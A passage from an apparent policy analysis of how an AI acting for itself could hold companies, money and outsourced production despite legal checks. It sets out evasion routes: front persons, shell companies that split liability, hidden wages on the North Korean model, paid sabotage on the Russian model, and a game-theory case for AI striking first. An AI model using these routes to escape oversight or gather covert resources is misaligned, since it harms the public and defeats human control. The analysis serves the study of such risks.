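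Company registration is the weakest check. Britain's is stricter, since every company there needs at least one human director, and new directors have had to verify their identity with the companies register since November 2025. Opening a bank account is usually the hardest step, because banks can face very large fines for letting criminals use their accounts. The bank also monitors the account after it opens and asks questions when payments don't fit the business the customer described.

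Employers check the people they hire but are hardly ever checked themselves. Andon Market's AI didn't tell its first applicants that it would be their manager, and no official was required to tell them either. Workers can also defeat the employer's check more easily from a distance, as North Koreans have done by getting remote jobs at American companies under other people's names.

For a short time the US also planned a central list of company owners. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, to FinCEN, a unit of the Treasury. FinCEN exempted American companies through an interim rule in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026, according to Steptoe's *FinCEN Issues Final Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. It will also delete what Americans had already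 reported, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Only some foreign companies that register to do business in the US still have to report, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting* reports that nearly two dozen states have sued to block the change.

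The list would not have exposed every AI with a front person, because the company could have reported the front person. But a false report was a crime, so the front person would have taken a risk that no longer exists. Investigators could also have searched the list for a name that appeared behind hundreds of companies. Now they have to ask the banks, and a company that trades only in cryptocurrency may not have a bank.

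The European Union is tightening its rules on disclosing who owns and controls companies. A regulation adopted in 2024, most of which applies from July 2027, treats anyone who owns 25% or more of a company, or controls it by other means, as a beneficial owner. A company that can't identify such a person must explain why and name its senior managers, who have to be human beings. To expose front persons, the regulation also requires people who hold shares or directorships on somebody else's behalf to disclose whom they act for, though it relies on them to tell the truth.

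These rules assume that a long enough search will always find a human. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes a system that would treat a chain of control as dormant, and refuse it any active powers, if it ends in a machine or an empty company with no accountable human. A machine that sets its own goals would also need live human oversight. This would be a sensible default for banks, but it would stop only AIs that had no person acting as a front.

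A willing front person weakens all of these checks, which establish that somebody exists, matches their documents and accepts legal responsibility. The front person does exist and does own the company, so much of what they tell the bank is true, but none of the documents shows whose instructions they follow. This problem is much older than AI, and it is why banks look at how an account is used as well as whose name is on it.

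Front persons can still take an AI's assets, and they will want to be paid for the risk of prison. An AI that needed one small company might find a single person it could rely on, but owning factories in a dozen countries would require dozens of people, each of whom could steal from it or talk to the police. If each of 50 front persons independently had a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that all 50 stayed loyal through the year would be about 8%. The checks are therefore better at limiting how large a hidden business can grow than at preventing a small one.

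### A human has to do the dismissing

The EU's Platform Work Directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. The worker is entitled to written reasons and can ask for a review, which the company must answer within two weeks. The directive covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026.

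Under the directive, an AI can still assign jobs and track how quickly people do them, as long as the company explains the system to its workers and people regularly evaluate its effects. The humans who oversee the system must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the company may not punish them for doing so. These rules help address the problem of human managers who approve everything, but they can't ensure that reviewers read the files.

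A large AI-run business could cheaply comply with a requirement that a person review each worker's removal. If an AI directed 10,000 couriers and wanted to remove 3% of them each month, two full-time employees could review all 300 cases at an hour each. The two employees could do little to limit the size of the business, but they would see how it treated workers and could report it.

Many AI employers would fall outside the directive. A café with ordinary staff isn't a platform, so the baristas in Stockholm would rely on general employment and data protection law, which gives people some protection against decisions made entirely by computer. RentAHuman would be covered only if it organises the work people do through it, rather than merely listing jobs. If an AI acting for itself were covered, it would need a human to make dismissal decisions, as Andon Labs' staff did in San Francisco. That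 human would in practice be another front person.

### Would legal rights make an AI safer?

All these barriers make it hard for an AI to hold property honestly. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think this makes conflict more likely. Humans can delete an AI or take whatever it has at any time, so an AI with its own aims has little to lose by attacking first. Humans who understand this have a reason to disable it before it attacks.

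Salib and Goldstein describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Some invented scores show how it works:

| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans try to disable it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI leaves humans alone | 3 each | AI 0, humans 4 |
| The AI tries to disable humans | AI 4, humans 0 | 1 each |

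If the AI expects to be left alone, attacking gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If it expects an attack, fighting back gives it 1 instead of 0. The same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1.

Salib and Goldstein would change the scores by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, rights that companies already have. The AI could then sell its work and keep what it earned. If trade adds 3 to each side's score, but only during peace, then peace gives each side 6. Attacking a peaceful partner still gives only 4, so neither side has a reason to attack first. But a side that expects an attack still does better to fight, so these rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

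The argument depends heavily on how much an AI could win by force. If it could disable humanity and keep everything, it might value victory at 10 instead of 4, and a share of trade worth 6 wouldn't restrain it. Rights would be most useful with AIs capable enough to be worth trading with but too weak to win a war, and nobody knows how long AIs will stay in that range. The AI would also have to believe that humans won't revoke its rights once they no longer need its work.

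Erik Hoel, of Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Rights Monster* they argue that almost any rights for AI would lead to more rights, until humans lost control. Hoel writes in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026) that freedom from control is "what rights are for". Companies have gained many rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money on American elections, and an AI that ran a company could use all of them.

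Their most concrete worry is about companies that copy themselves. In their scenario, as Markovic describes it, thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, and do business in the US and Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files lawsuits, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and creates new companies to hold those assets.

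Each company could also treat fines as a business cost. If breaking a rule would earn it $1 million and carried a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million fine, the expected fine would be $500,000, so the company would expect to come out $500,000 ahead. A human manager could make the same calculation but might also go to prison for breaking the rule.

Human criminals already use chains of shell companies, which are cheap to form. With some computing, AI could give every shell a competent manager. Each shell could then hire a lawyer and answer its letters on time, which would make the chain easier to defend. But each would still need a bank, or customers willing to pay it in some other way. The Delaware draft would make the scheme difficult, because the committee must approve each company and an AIC can't own another AIC. The scheme therefore depends on a more permissive place and on banks elsewhere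 that accept its companies as customers.

Hoel and Aguirre propose requiring each company to name a person who really controls it and answers for its actions. They also propose a national register that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor, and international banking standards that could cut off companies without such a person from the financial system. They admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human. This is a serious gap, since an AI that could afford thousands of companies could probably also afford to pay people to do this.

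In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon are mainly concerned with future AIs that might have the same standing as human beings. They argue that even if AIs had that standing, US law would allow the authorities to suspend a dangerous one, provided that they stored it so that they could restart it later. They are less worried about companies, because the state creates a company and can dissolve it. They treat that power as an off-switch that already exists.

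This argument is convincing for a single company in a well-run state. It is less convincing for a group of companies that has moved its money before the dissolution order arrives, because dissolving a company doesn't switch off the software that ran it. Dissolution would also shut down the software only under a rule like Delaware's, which requires the applicant to be able to terminate the AI.

Even an AI company with honest owners may cause harm it can't pay for, and Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, asks who pays then. *From Slaves to Synths?* makes the basic objection that a manufacturer could tell victims to collect from the machine, which is useless if the machine owns nothing. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Zucca shows that requiring each company to hold some capital doesn't solve this, because AI companies cost almost nothing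 to create.

Suppose an owner runs 100 AIs, each of which has a 1% chance every year of causing $1 million of damage. A safety check costing $5,000 per AI would prevent it. Checking all the AIs costs $500,000 and prevents $1 million of expected damage, so it is clearly worthwhile. If one company with $1 million of capital runs all the AIs, it has a 63% chance of at least one accident, which would take everything it has. Its expected loss is about $630,000, so it pays for the checks.

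Now suppose the owner splits the business into 100 companies with $10,000 each, keeping the total capital the same. No accident can now cost the owner more than $10,000. The group's expected loss falls to $10,000 a year, so the owner skips the checks. Each victim gets $10,000 and bears the other $990,000 of the loss.

Zucca is also concerned that many AI companies run on the same model. One defect could cause accidents in all of them in the same week, so pooling the risk through insurance doesn't work well. A capital rule like the one insurers use, which requires enough money to survive 99.5% of years, might not cover such a defect at all. A defect likely to appear once in 300 years falls in the remaining 0.5%, so nobody has to hold money against it. Only the model's developer can prevent the defect, but under current rules the developer bears a small fraction of the harm.

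Zucca concludes that the law could safely limit liability for AI companies if it added up the liabilities of all those under common control, and if it required developers to pay for harm caused by defects in their models and hold capital for that purpose. The Delaware draft does neither. Its committee could turn away an owner who was obviously splitting up a business, but only during the trial. Nobody reviews the ordinary LLCs that owners already let an AI run.

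## How firms control production they outsource

The purchasing argument relies on comparing AI systems to companies that sell physical products but own few factories, such as Apple and Nvidia. Boeing tried to become more like them when it developed the 787 airliner. All three could readily open bank accounts and sign contracts, so their experience shows how much control a purchase gives a buyer that faces no legal obstacles.

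### Apple's engineers and Apple's machines

Apple said in its annual report filed in November 2024 that outsourcing partners make substantially all of its hardware, mainly in China, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam. edgar.tools' *Commitments, Contingencies and Supply Concentrations* reproduces the passage. The best known partner is Foxconn, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer.

The journalist Patrick McGee describes a much more hands-on arrangement in *Apple in China* (2025). He did about 200 interviews for the book, according to Analyse Asia's *How Apple Accidentally Built China's Tech Superpower and Can't Escape*. In TaiwanPlus' *How Apple Developed China's Tech Landscape With Patrick McGee*, he says Apple has sent "literal planeloads of engineers" to dozens of factories since the early 2000s to help install advanced equipment and train the staff. Hundreds of the engineers worked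 with Foxconn's employees on specifications that seemed impossible to meet, according to Inside Story's review of the book.

A contract can't easily cover this kind of work, because at the start neither side knows how to make the part. Suppose Apple wants a metal case with a finish that nobody has produced in large numbers. Engineers try it on the line, look at the rejects, change the cutting tool or the design, and try again. Foxconn's staff know how the machines behave and Apple's know which design changes are acceptable, so they find the answer faster when they work side by side.

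Apple also supplied expensive machinery, some of it unique, which Foxconn can't use for another brand's phones without permission. The Asian Century Institute calls Apple's control over Foxconn's factories "maniacal", even though Apple owned no production plants in China. Foxconn's income grew enormously, but its profit margin fell year after year. In recent years its operating margin has been about 3%.

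McGee estimates that Apple has invested $55 billion a year in China since 2015, mainly in machinery and training, according to Open Forum's *How Apple built China*. That is about four times the yearly rate of the CHIPS Act, the American programme that offered chip manufacturers $52 billion over four years. But McGee's speakers' agency, WWSG, reports that Apple committed in 2015 to spending $275 billion over five years, which is also $55 billion a year. The estimate may therefore reflect a pledge more than a count of what Apple spent.

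Apple's accounts for 2015 to 2019 show that it spent $10–14 billion a year on buildings and equipment worldwide. Most of the $55 billion must therefore have gone on something else, perhaps the wages of suppliers' workers. Even so, a buyer that wanted as much control over its suppliers as Apple has would probably need to put billions of dollars' worth of its own machines in their factories.

Apple estimates that it has trained at least 28 million workers since 2008, most of them in China, McGee writes in an article on WWSG's website. That is about 1.6 million a year. Assembly workers often leave after a few months, so many of the 28 million probably learned one task and left. The technicians who learned to run and repair difficult machines matter more, but the total doesn't show how many there are.

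All this training made Apple dependent too. By McGee's account, it concentrated about 90% of its production in China. It could move an order from one supplier there to another, but it couldn't quickly leave the country because nearly all of its suppliers, machines and trained people were there. An Apple engineer quoted by WBUR (2025) complained that the company had "trained a whole country" that was now using that training against it. Chinese phone makers such as Huawei and Oppo grew into strong competitors.

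McGee argues that Beijing tolerated Apple's methods because it wanted Chinese industry to learn from them. The Internet Governance Project's *A review of Apple in China* (2025) objects that Apple benefited enormously too, and that an open, competitive world market explains the result better than he realises. The two disagree mostly about credit and blame, and both imply that a customer who teaches a factory a difficult skill can't take that knowledge back. An AI that taught its suppliers would have the same problem.

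Apple's annual report also mentions the risk that suppliers may prefer to make common components instead of the customised ones Apple needs. A firm can protect itself by promising to buy the components. opencapital.sh's *Unrecorded Unconditional Purchase Obligation* puts Apple's purchase commitments of this kind at about $27.7 billion in early 2026, and Nvidia's are many times larger.

### Nvidia's promises and TSMC's decisions

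TSMC makes the Nvidia processors used in most AI data centres and packages many of them with memory, which comes mainly from three manufacturers. Other firms make the substrate, a layered board that connects the packaged chip to the rest of the computer, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn assemble the finished systems. These firms have to invest long before Nvidia sells anything, and would lose money if the orders never came. Nvidia takes on part of that risk by committing to buy from them.

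Nvidia's supply-related commitments were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to the finance chief's commentary on Boardroom Alpha, and $390 billion a year later, as Schilling reports in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Quarterly revenue doubled to $115.8 billion over the same period, so the commitments grew from less than three months' revenue to about ten months'. Memory alone accounted for $160 billion in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Commitments to customers bring the October 2026 total to $540 billion, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

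Nvidia had prepaid $3.5 billion for supply and capacity, about 7% of the $50.3 billion it had promised at the time, according to a summary of its quarterly filing, *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*. Suppliers accept its promise to pay the rest because they know the company, can read its accounts and could sue it. A new customer with no track record would probably have to prepay a much larger share, so the same cash would secure much less capacity.

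Purchase commitments of this size can also lead to losses. In 2025 the US government began requiring export licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia had already bought parts and promised to buy more, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and obligations it no longer needed. Nvidia could easily absorb the loss, but a smaller buyer with the same commitments might not have survived.

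A supplier can expand its capacity greatly in response to a promise, but doing so takes time. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should start in the second half of 2027, and the full addition should be ready by the third quarter of 2028. Even with a willing supplier and one of the world's richest companies as the customer, expanding an existing site takes almost two years.

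In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that it takes more than five years to develop a technology and a product, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production. Customers therefore work with TSMC's engineers and design their chips around a process while it is still under development, and TSMC learns their product and production plans for several years ahead. This helps both sides plan, but a customer that wants the most advanced chips has to tell TSMC a great deal, which makes it harder to hide what it is building.

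TSMC then decides for itself how much to build. Its planners check customers' forecasts against cloud companies' finances, data-centre construction and power supply. It has sent a team to the United States to check on the power and the building sites, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. TSMC found that demand still exceeded supply and expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Yet in the same week it raised its forecast for sales growth and left its capital budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

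Nvidia also can't decide who gets scarce capacity, because that decision is TSMC's. Wei insists that TSMC doesn't "play favorites", according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. Outsiders can't check this, and ordering early surely gives big customers some advantage. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that people in the supply chain see TSMC asserting its bargaining power more and more openly.

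Money gives a buyer much more control over a supplier it can replace than over one it can't. Apple can give Foxconn's assembly work to other firms, such as Luxshare in China, but only TSMC can make Nvidia's most advanced chips in the quantities Nvidia needs. This difference shows in the suppliers' profits. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC kept about 60 cents of operating profit from each dollar of sales, about twenty times Foxconn's share.

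A customer that built its own factory would still have this problem. Elon Musk plans a chip plant called Terafab, and TSMC has discussed using some of its capacity. Wei said that various forms of cooperation were possible but that TSMC must operate the factory, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. On those terms, Musk's side could have formal authority because it owned the building and the machines, but TSMC's staff would have most of the real authority because they know how to run the factory.

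### Boeing buys a supplier's factory

For the 787, Boeing handed over much more of the design than Apple or Nvidia does. It had about 50 partners, according to a special report by Reuters, and many of them designed and built their sections of the aircraft. A widely quoted estimate is that suppliers did about 70% of the work, compared with 35–50% for Boeing's older 737. The partners also invested their own money, which reduced Boeing's upfront spending.

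In 2007 a director at Vought, which made two sections of the rear fuselage in South Carolina, predicted that Boeing's approach would set the standard for bringing products to market quickly, according to *What's Causing Huge Delays for the Boeing 787 Dreamliner?* (Design News, 2009). The first customer got its aircraft in September 2011, more than three years late. By then the programme had cost over $32 billion, according to the *Seattle Times*, several times what Boeing had originally planned to spend on development.

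Boeing's contract with Vought wasn't enough to control production. After the first six-month delay, Boeing executive Scott Strode took control of Vought's production and supply chain for all of Boeing's airliners, FlightGlobal reported. Vought admitted errors and welcomed the help, but the delay kept growing. Boeing agreed to buy the plant in July 2009, when the delay had reached nearly two years.

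The price was $580 million, and Boeing also released Vought from repaying $422 million in advances, according to Defense Daily, so it gave up about $1 billion in all. Boeing could hardly have threatened to move the work, because no other factory was equipped to make those sections and the whole aircraft was waiting for them. The advances gave it little leverage either, since demanding repayment might have ruined its only supplier. A customer that has paid a deposit on a mould has the same problem, but Boeing had only one possible supplier and was already late.

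When it announced the purchase, Boeing said owning the plant would speed up production and strengthen its ability to develop large composite structures. It also promised to do more of the design work itself for the next version of the 787. Many of its employees blamed the delays on splitting the engineering among too many companies. Boeing defended its partners and said their work and investment had made the aircraft possible, which may well be true.

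However, ownership didn't prevent every defect. In 2020 Boeing found badly fitting joints in fuselage sections from the same South Carolina plant, and it delivered almost no 787s for most of the time between late 2020 and August 2022. An owner can replace managers and pay for more inspectors, but it still has to detect defects.

A supplier's losses can also give it bargaining power when the buyer depends on its parts. Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the nose of the 787, depended on Boeing for 64% of its revenue, but lost money on the nose contract until Boeing provided cash and agreed to new terms, according to Fortune (2024). Boeing needed the parts, so it couldn't simply hold Spirit to the old price and let it fail. In December 2025, Boeing completed its purchase of much of Spirit, including plants for major 787 structures, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing, Airbus Complete Deal to Split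 Spirit Aerosystems Assets* (2025).

The engineer Michael Pecht and colleagues blame the outsourcing itself. They concluded that spreading critical structures over so many firms made coordination harder and let suppliers act opportunistically, according to the University of Maryland's *Lessons from Boeing's 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX* (2026). The 787 was also Boeing's first airliner with a mostly composite body, so it would probably have been late however Boeing organised production, though perhaps by less.

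An AI could have helped Boeing by checking all 50 partners' designs against each other every night and warning when two sections wouldn't fit. It would have had more trouble finding out that a partner was short of trained mechanics, because a supplier in difficulty has good reason to keep reporting that it is on schedule. Boeing sent an executive to find out and still ended up buying the factory.

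### What the AI boom moved in a year

The current rush to build AI data centres is a test of how fast money can redirect industry when buyers have plenty to spend and suppliers want to sell. In August 2026 Nvidia said that the five largest cloud companies would invest nearly $800 billion that year and $1.3 trillion in 2027.

Memory chip production responded fastest. AI processors use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which the main manufacturers can make largely in plants that previously made ordinary memory. The chipmaker Micron estimates that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary memory. If a factory processes 100 wafers a day, each yielding one unit of ordinary memory, and switches 30 of them to high-bandwidth memory, it makes 10 units of high-bandwidth memory and 70 of ordinary memory. It still processes 100 wafers a day, but buyers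 of ordinary memory get 30% less.

Phones and computers use the same ordinary memory that AI buyers are ordering, so their prices have gone up. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. It also expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

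AI isn't responsible for the whole decline, since TSMC also blames economic uncertainty for weak consumer demand. But Nvidia told investors in August that the AI build-out was largely to blame for the memory shortage. Memory makers served data centres first because AI companies offered more money, not because anyone ordered them to. Within about a year, factories overseas were making less for buyers of cheap phones. This is strong evidence that a buyer can redirect industry without owning it.

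New capacity takes much longer, as the announced schedules show.

| What buyers want | When they get it |
|---|---|
| A larger share of existing memory output | Within about a year |
| More substrates from Kinsus | From late 2027, in full by the third quarter of 2028 |
| The latest extra TSMC factory for 3-nanometre chips | First half of 2028 |
| Land, power and a building for a data centre | Often two to three years |
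| A new chip factory running at full output | Three to five years |
| A new generation of chip technology | Five to seven years |

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in a remark directed at Musk that a chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to bring up to speed, SemiWiki reports. To get some extra output sooner, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre machines in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips. But chipmaking machines are also in short supply, so TSMC can't expand as fast as it would like, even with $110 billion in cash and securities.

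Sales figures overstate growth in physical production. TSMC expects its 2026 revenue to rise by 44% in dollars, but its capacity has historically grown by only about 4–9% a year. Unless capacity grows much faster than usual in 2026, most of the extra revenue will come from more expensive, more advanced chips and heavier use of existing machines. Similarly, Nvidia earns about $40 billion per gigawatt of data centre from its newest systems, compared with $25 billion from the previous generation. Customers paying that 60% more get systems that do far more work, but they don't get 60% more machines.

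Nvidia still can't buy all it wants. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia said that customers' forecasts pointed to its sales doubling in the next financial year, but that supply would allow growth of only about 70%, which would leave about 15% of demand unmet. In November it raised its sales forecast, though higher prices may account for part of the increase. It also had to accept what memory makers charged, which was the main reason it expected in August that its gross margin would fall from 75% to 71–72% by the end of the year.

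Some AI companies have also needed credit backing as well as money. According to Nvidia, the leading AI laboratories are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit records can support, and they lack the long contracts and credit ratings that lenders want. Nvidia has therefore invested nearly $50 billion in them and agreed to back one laboratory's credit for almost two gigawatts of computing. That capacity would be worth about $120 billion, based on the $60 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, quotes for a complete data centre.

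Nvidia profits from vouching for the laboratories in this way because they spend the money on its chips. The arrangement also shows how much a track record matters, since some of these laboratories still need an older firm's backing despite their fame and rapidly growing revenue. An AI with its own money and a two-year-old trading company would be in a much worse position.

### What a buyer could do from a distance

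Much of what Apple and Nvidia give their suppliers is information and money, which an AI could send from anywhere. It could design the product, forecast demand, pay deposits and compare thousands of test results from different factories, and it might do some of this better than people. TSMC plans around its customers' product schedules several years ahead, so it would welcome an AI customer that produced an accurate schedule and kept to it.

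The work of Apple's engineers is harder to replace. Instead of flying engineers to the factory, an AI could hire a local technician with a head camera and talk him through the problem. That might work for a blocked feeder or a wrong setting, but not as well for a finish that nobody has achieved before, because the person holding the part has to notice what is wrong with it. The factory would also have to allow the camera, and a firm that makes parts for competing customers, as TSMC does, has strong reasons to refuse.

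A reputation takes time to build, and a buyer without Nvidia's record might have to start with small orders. Apple owns machines on suppliers' lines, and Boeing bought a plant. An AI acting for itself would also need a front person to do either.

An AI that does the purchasing inside one of these companies already has all of these means of control. It could send the company's engineers to a factory, make promises in the company's name and move its machines from one supplier to another. If Nvidia let an AI run its supply chain, the AI would start with $390 billion of orders and suppliers that already respond to Nvidia. It would still have to wait until 2028 for the substrates, and TSMC would still decide how many factories to build. Within those limits, it would probably have more influence over physical production than any independent AI business could get for many years.

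Apple, Nvidia and Boeing were also lawful buyers that their suppliers knew and wanted. Beijing welcomed Apple because Chinese industry was learning from it, and American federal, state and city governments are supporting the factories TSMC is building in Arizona. None had to hide its orders, and no government was trying to put any of them out of business. Huawei was a known customer with plenty of money too, but TSMC stopped making its chips in 2020 because of American export rules.

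## Historical cases of money set against state power

Apple, Nvidia and Boeing had government support. An AI acting for itself might have to earn and spend money while governments tried to stop it. Some states and companies have operated under such opposition. They were able to buy some of what they wanted but not all of it, and they all had resources besides money.

### Wages earned under false names

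United Nations sanctions bar other countries from giving North Koreans work permits. North Korea evades the ban by having programmers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven states that tracks breaches of the sanctions, estimates in *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) that the programmers earned $350–800 million in 2024, slightly less than the year before. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts the 2024 figure at nearly $800 million and says the state reportedly takes most of the wages.

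The higher figure, $800 million, is hard to reconcile with the number of workers. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team counts roughly 1,600 to 3,100 workers, at home and abroad, and puts their average earnings at about $10,000 a month. That comes to between $190 million and $370 million a year. The team calls its headcount conservative, so it may have missed some workers, but the lower half of the income range still looks more likely.

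American courts have convicted several people who helped North Korean IT workers get jobs at US companies. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes the largest case, in which Christina Chapman helped workers get jobs at 309 companies, including a major television network, an aerospace manufacturer and a carmaker. Two men ran a similar scheme from New Jersey, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, and CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* covers two smaller schemes. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had charged 14 people and carried out operations at more than 40 suspected sites in Texas. Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (2026)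 reports that the indicted group had earned over $3 million.

| Case | Companies deceived | Earned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona woman, July 2025 | 309 in the US | Over $17 million | 102 months in prison |
| Two New Jersey men, April 2026 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | 108 and 92 months |
| Two other Americans, May 2026 | Almost 70 | $1.2 million | 18 months each |
| Group indicted in October 2026 | About 70 | Over $3 million | Two arrests |

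These schemes brought in about $26 million over several years, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for 2024 alone. Some of the rest came from companies in Europe and elsewhere, which American prosecutors wouldn't normally pursue. Still, the prosecutions have evidently left most of the income untouched.

The employers' identity checks failed partly because the workers used the stolen identities of real Americans, 68 in the Arizona case and more than 80 in the New Jersey case. Paid helpers in the United States made it look as though the workers lived there, and received the workers' wages. When Chapman was sentenced, an FBI official said that North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". The workers also applied to two US government agencies and mostly failed, which suggests that stricter checks work better.

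The helpers were paid surprisingly little. In the New Jersey case, six of them shared nearly $700,000, or about 14% of what the scheme earned. They averaged under $120,000 each for work that spanned about three years and led to sentences of up to nine years. These helpers either didn't ask for much or didn't understand the risk of prison, though other front persons may want extra pay for that risk.

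An AI could supply far more programmers than North Korea, but it would also need human helpers. Chapman's scheme earned $17 million with one main American helper, while the New Jersey scheme earned a little over $800,000 per helper. At those rates, secretly earning $1 billion in wages would take roughly 60 to 1,200 helpers, any of whom could lead the police to others. The cases suggest that an AI could secretly earn tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but that earning much more would depend more on recruiting people than on running more copies of itself.

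Some of North Korea's hidden income becomes equipment. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that one company with IT workers also tried to buy drone parts, and that a North Korean buyer planned to spend nearly $1 million in a dollar stablecoin on an armoured vehicle. But theft brings in more hidden income than wages do. North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, mostly in a single theft. An AI that was good at hacking might likewise make more from theft than from employment, though a large theft is much easier to notice than a few thousand salaries.

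### Strangers paid to do damage

A hidden employer has a harder task when it wants people to break the law for it. Since 2022 Russia has paid people, many of them recruited online, to commit sabotage in European countries that support Ukraine. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), published by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026. It identifies 172 perpetrators, about 95% of whom had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and finds that money was the perpetrators' most important motive.

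An earlier version of the count, made with the think tank GLOBSEC, suggests that recruits usually did the job. UNITED24 Media reports that it listed 110 incidents up to July 2025, of which 89 succeeded and 21 were foiled, a success rate of 81%. The true rate is almost certainly lower. The outlet also reports that the count's authors warned there could be many more foiled plots, because security services keep some secret. Recruits who agreed to a job and then did nothing probably don't appear in any count.

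People who study the recruitment are less impressed with the results. In OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defence institute, calls the recruitment "trash fishing" because so few attempts succeed, though he says they cost very little. One recruitment channel posted footage of supposed sabotage in Romania that never took place.

Much of the work was also poor. In September 2024 a group made two attempts to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplies Ukraine's army. The second pair of recruits, who had travelled from Spain, failed to set anything alight. According to ICCT, the organisers also sent a man to assess the damage, so the buyer was paying for inspection as well as the work.

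Data from the war itself also support this. *Behind the lines* (2025), by the conflict monitor ACLED, attributes about two-thirds of some 400 sabotage incidents inside Ukraine to locals hired by Russia, and compares most incidents there to aggravated vandalism. Ukraine also hires locals in Russia, but leaves the most ambitious attacks, such as those on aircraft and pipelines, to professionals. Amateurs can still do great harm, as when a group working for Russia burned down a London warehouse that stored aid for Ukraine. The group's leader was not a typical recruit, though, because he had approached Russian intelligence himself, out of conviction, rather than answering an advertisement.

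The share of saboteurs whom police caught is hard to estimate because many incidents become public only when an investigation ends, so lists of known cases overrepresent people who got caught. According to ICCT, German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified anyone, although some of those attempts may have had nothing to do with Russia. About half of the known perpetrators had travelled to the country for the job and left straight afterwards.

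Russia often didn't give the people it hired what it had promised them, according to *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, by the British defence institute RUSI. The payments it describes ranged from a few hundred to a few thousand euros. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius was promised €10,000 and got a used car. The theory of repeat dealing predicts this kind of cheating by a buyer that doesn't expect to hire the same person again.

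But Russia does reuse some recruits. In *Russia's low-level agents*, Schuurman (2026) studied 145 recruits and found that more than a third took part in several operations. In May 2026 Poland's internal security service reported that Russia was moving from individual recruits to professional networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both reports suggest that hiring strangers for one job at a time did not get Russia everything it wanted.

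Russia can tolerate a high failure rate because, as RUSI points out, even a failed attack frightens people and keeps the police busy. *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025), from the American research organisation CNA, argues that Russian intelligence now puts quantity ahead of precision. A construction project gets no such benefit from failure. If it needed 20 secret jobs to go right, with no second attempts, even a success rate of 81% per job would leave it with a chance of about 1.5%. The Russian campaign therefore suggests that an AI could hire people to cause disruption, but would struggle to build a secret factory in the same way.

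### Buyers whom governments cut off

Some buyers have been too large to hide from a hostile government and have had to manage after it cut them off.

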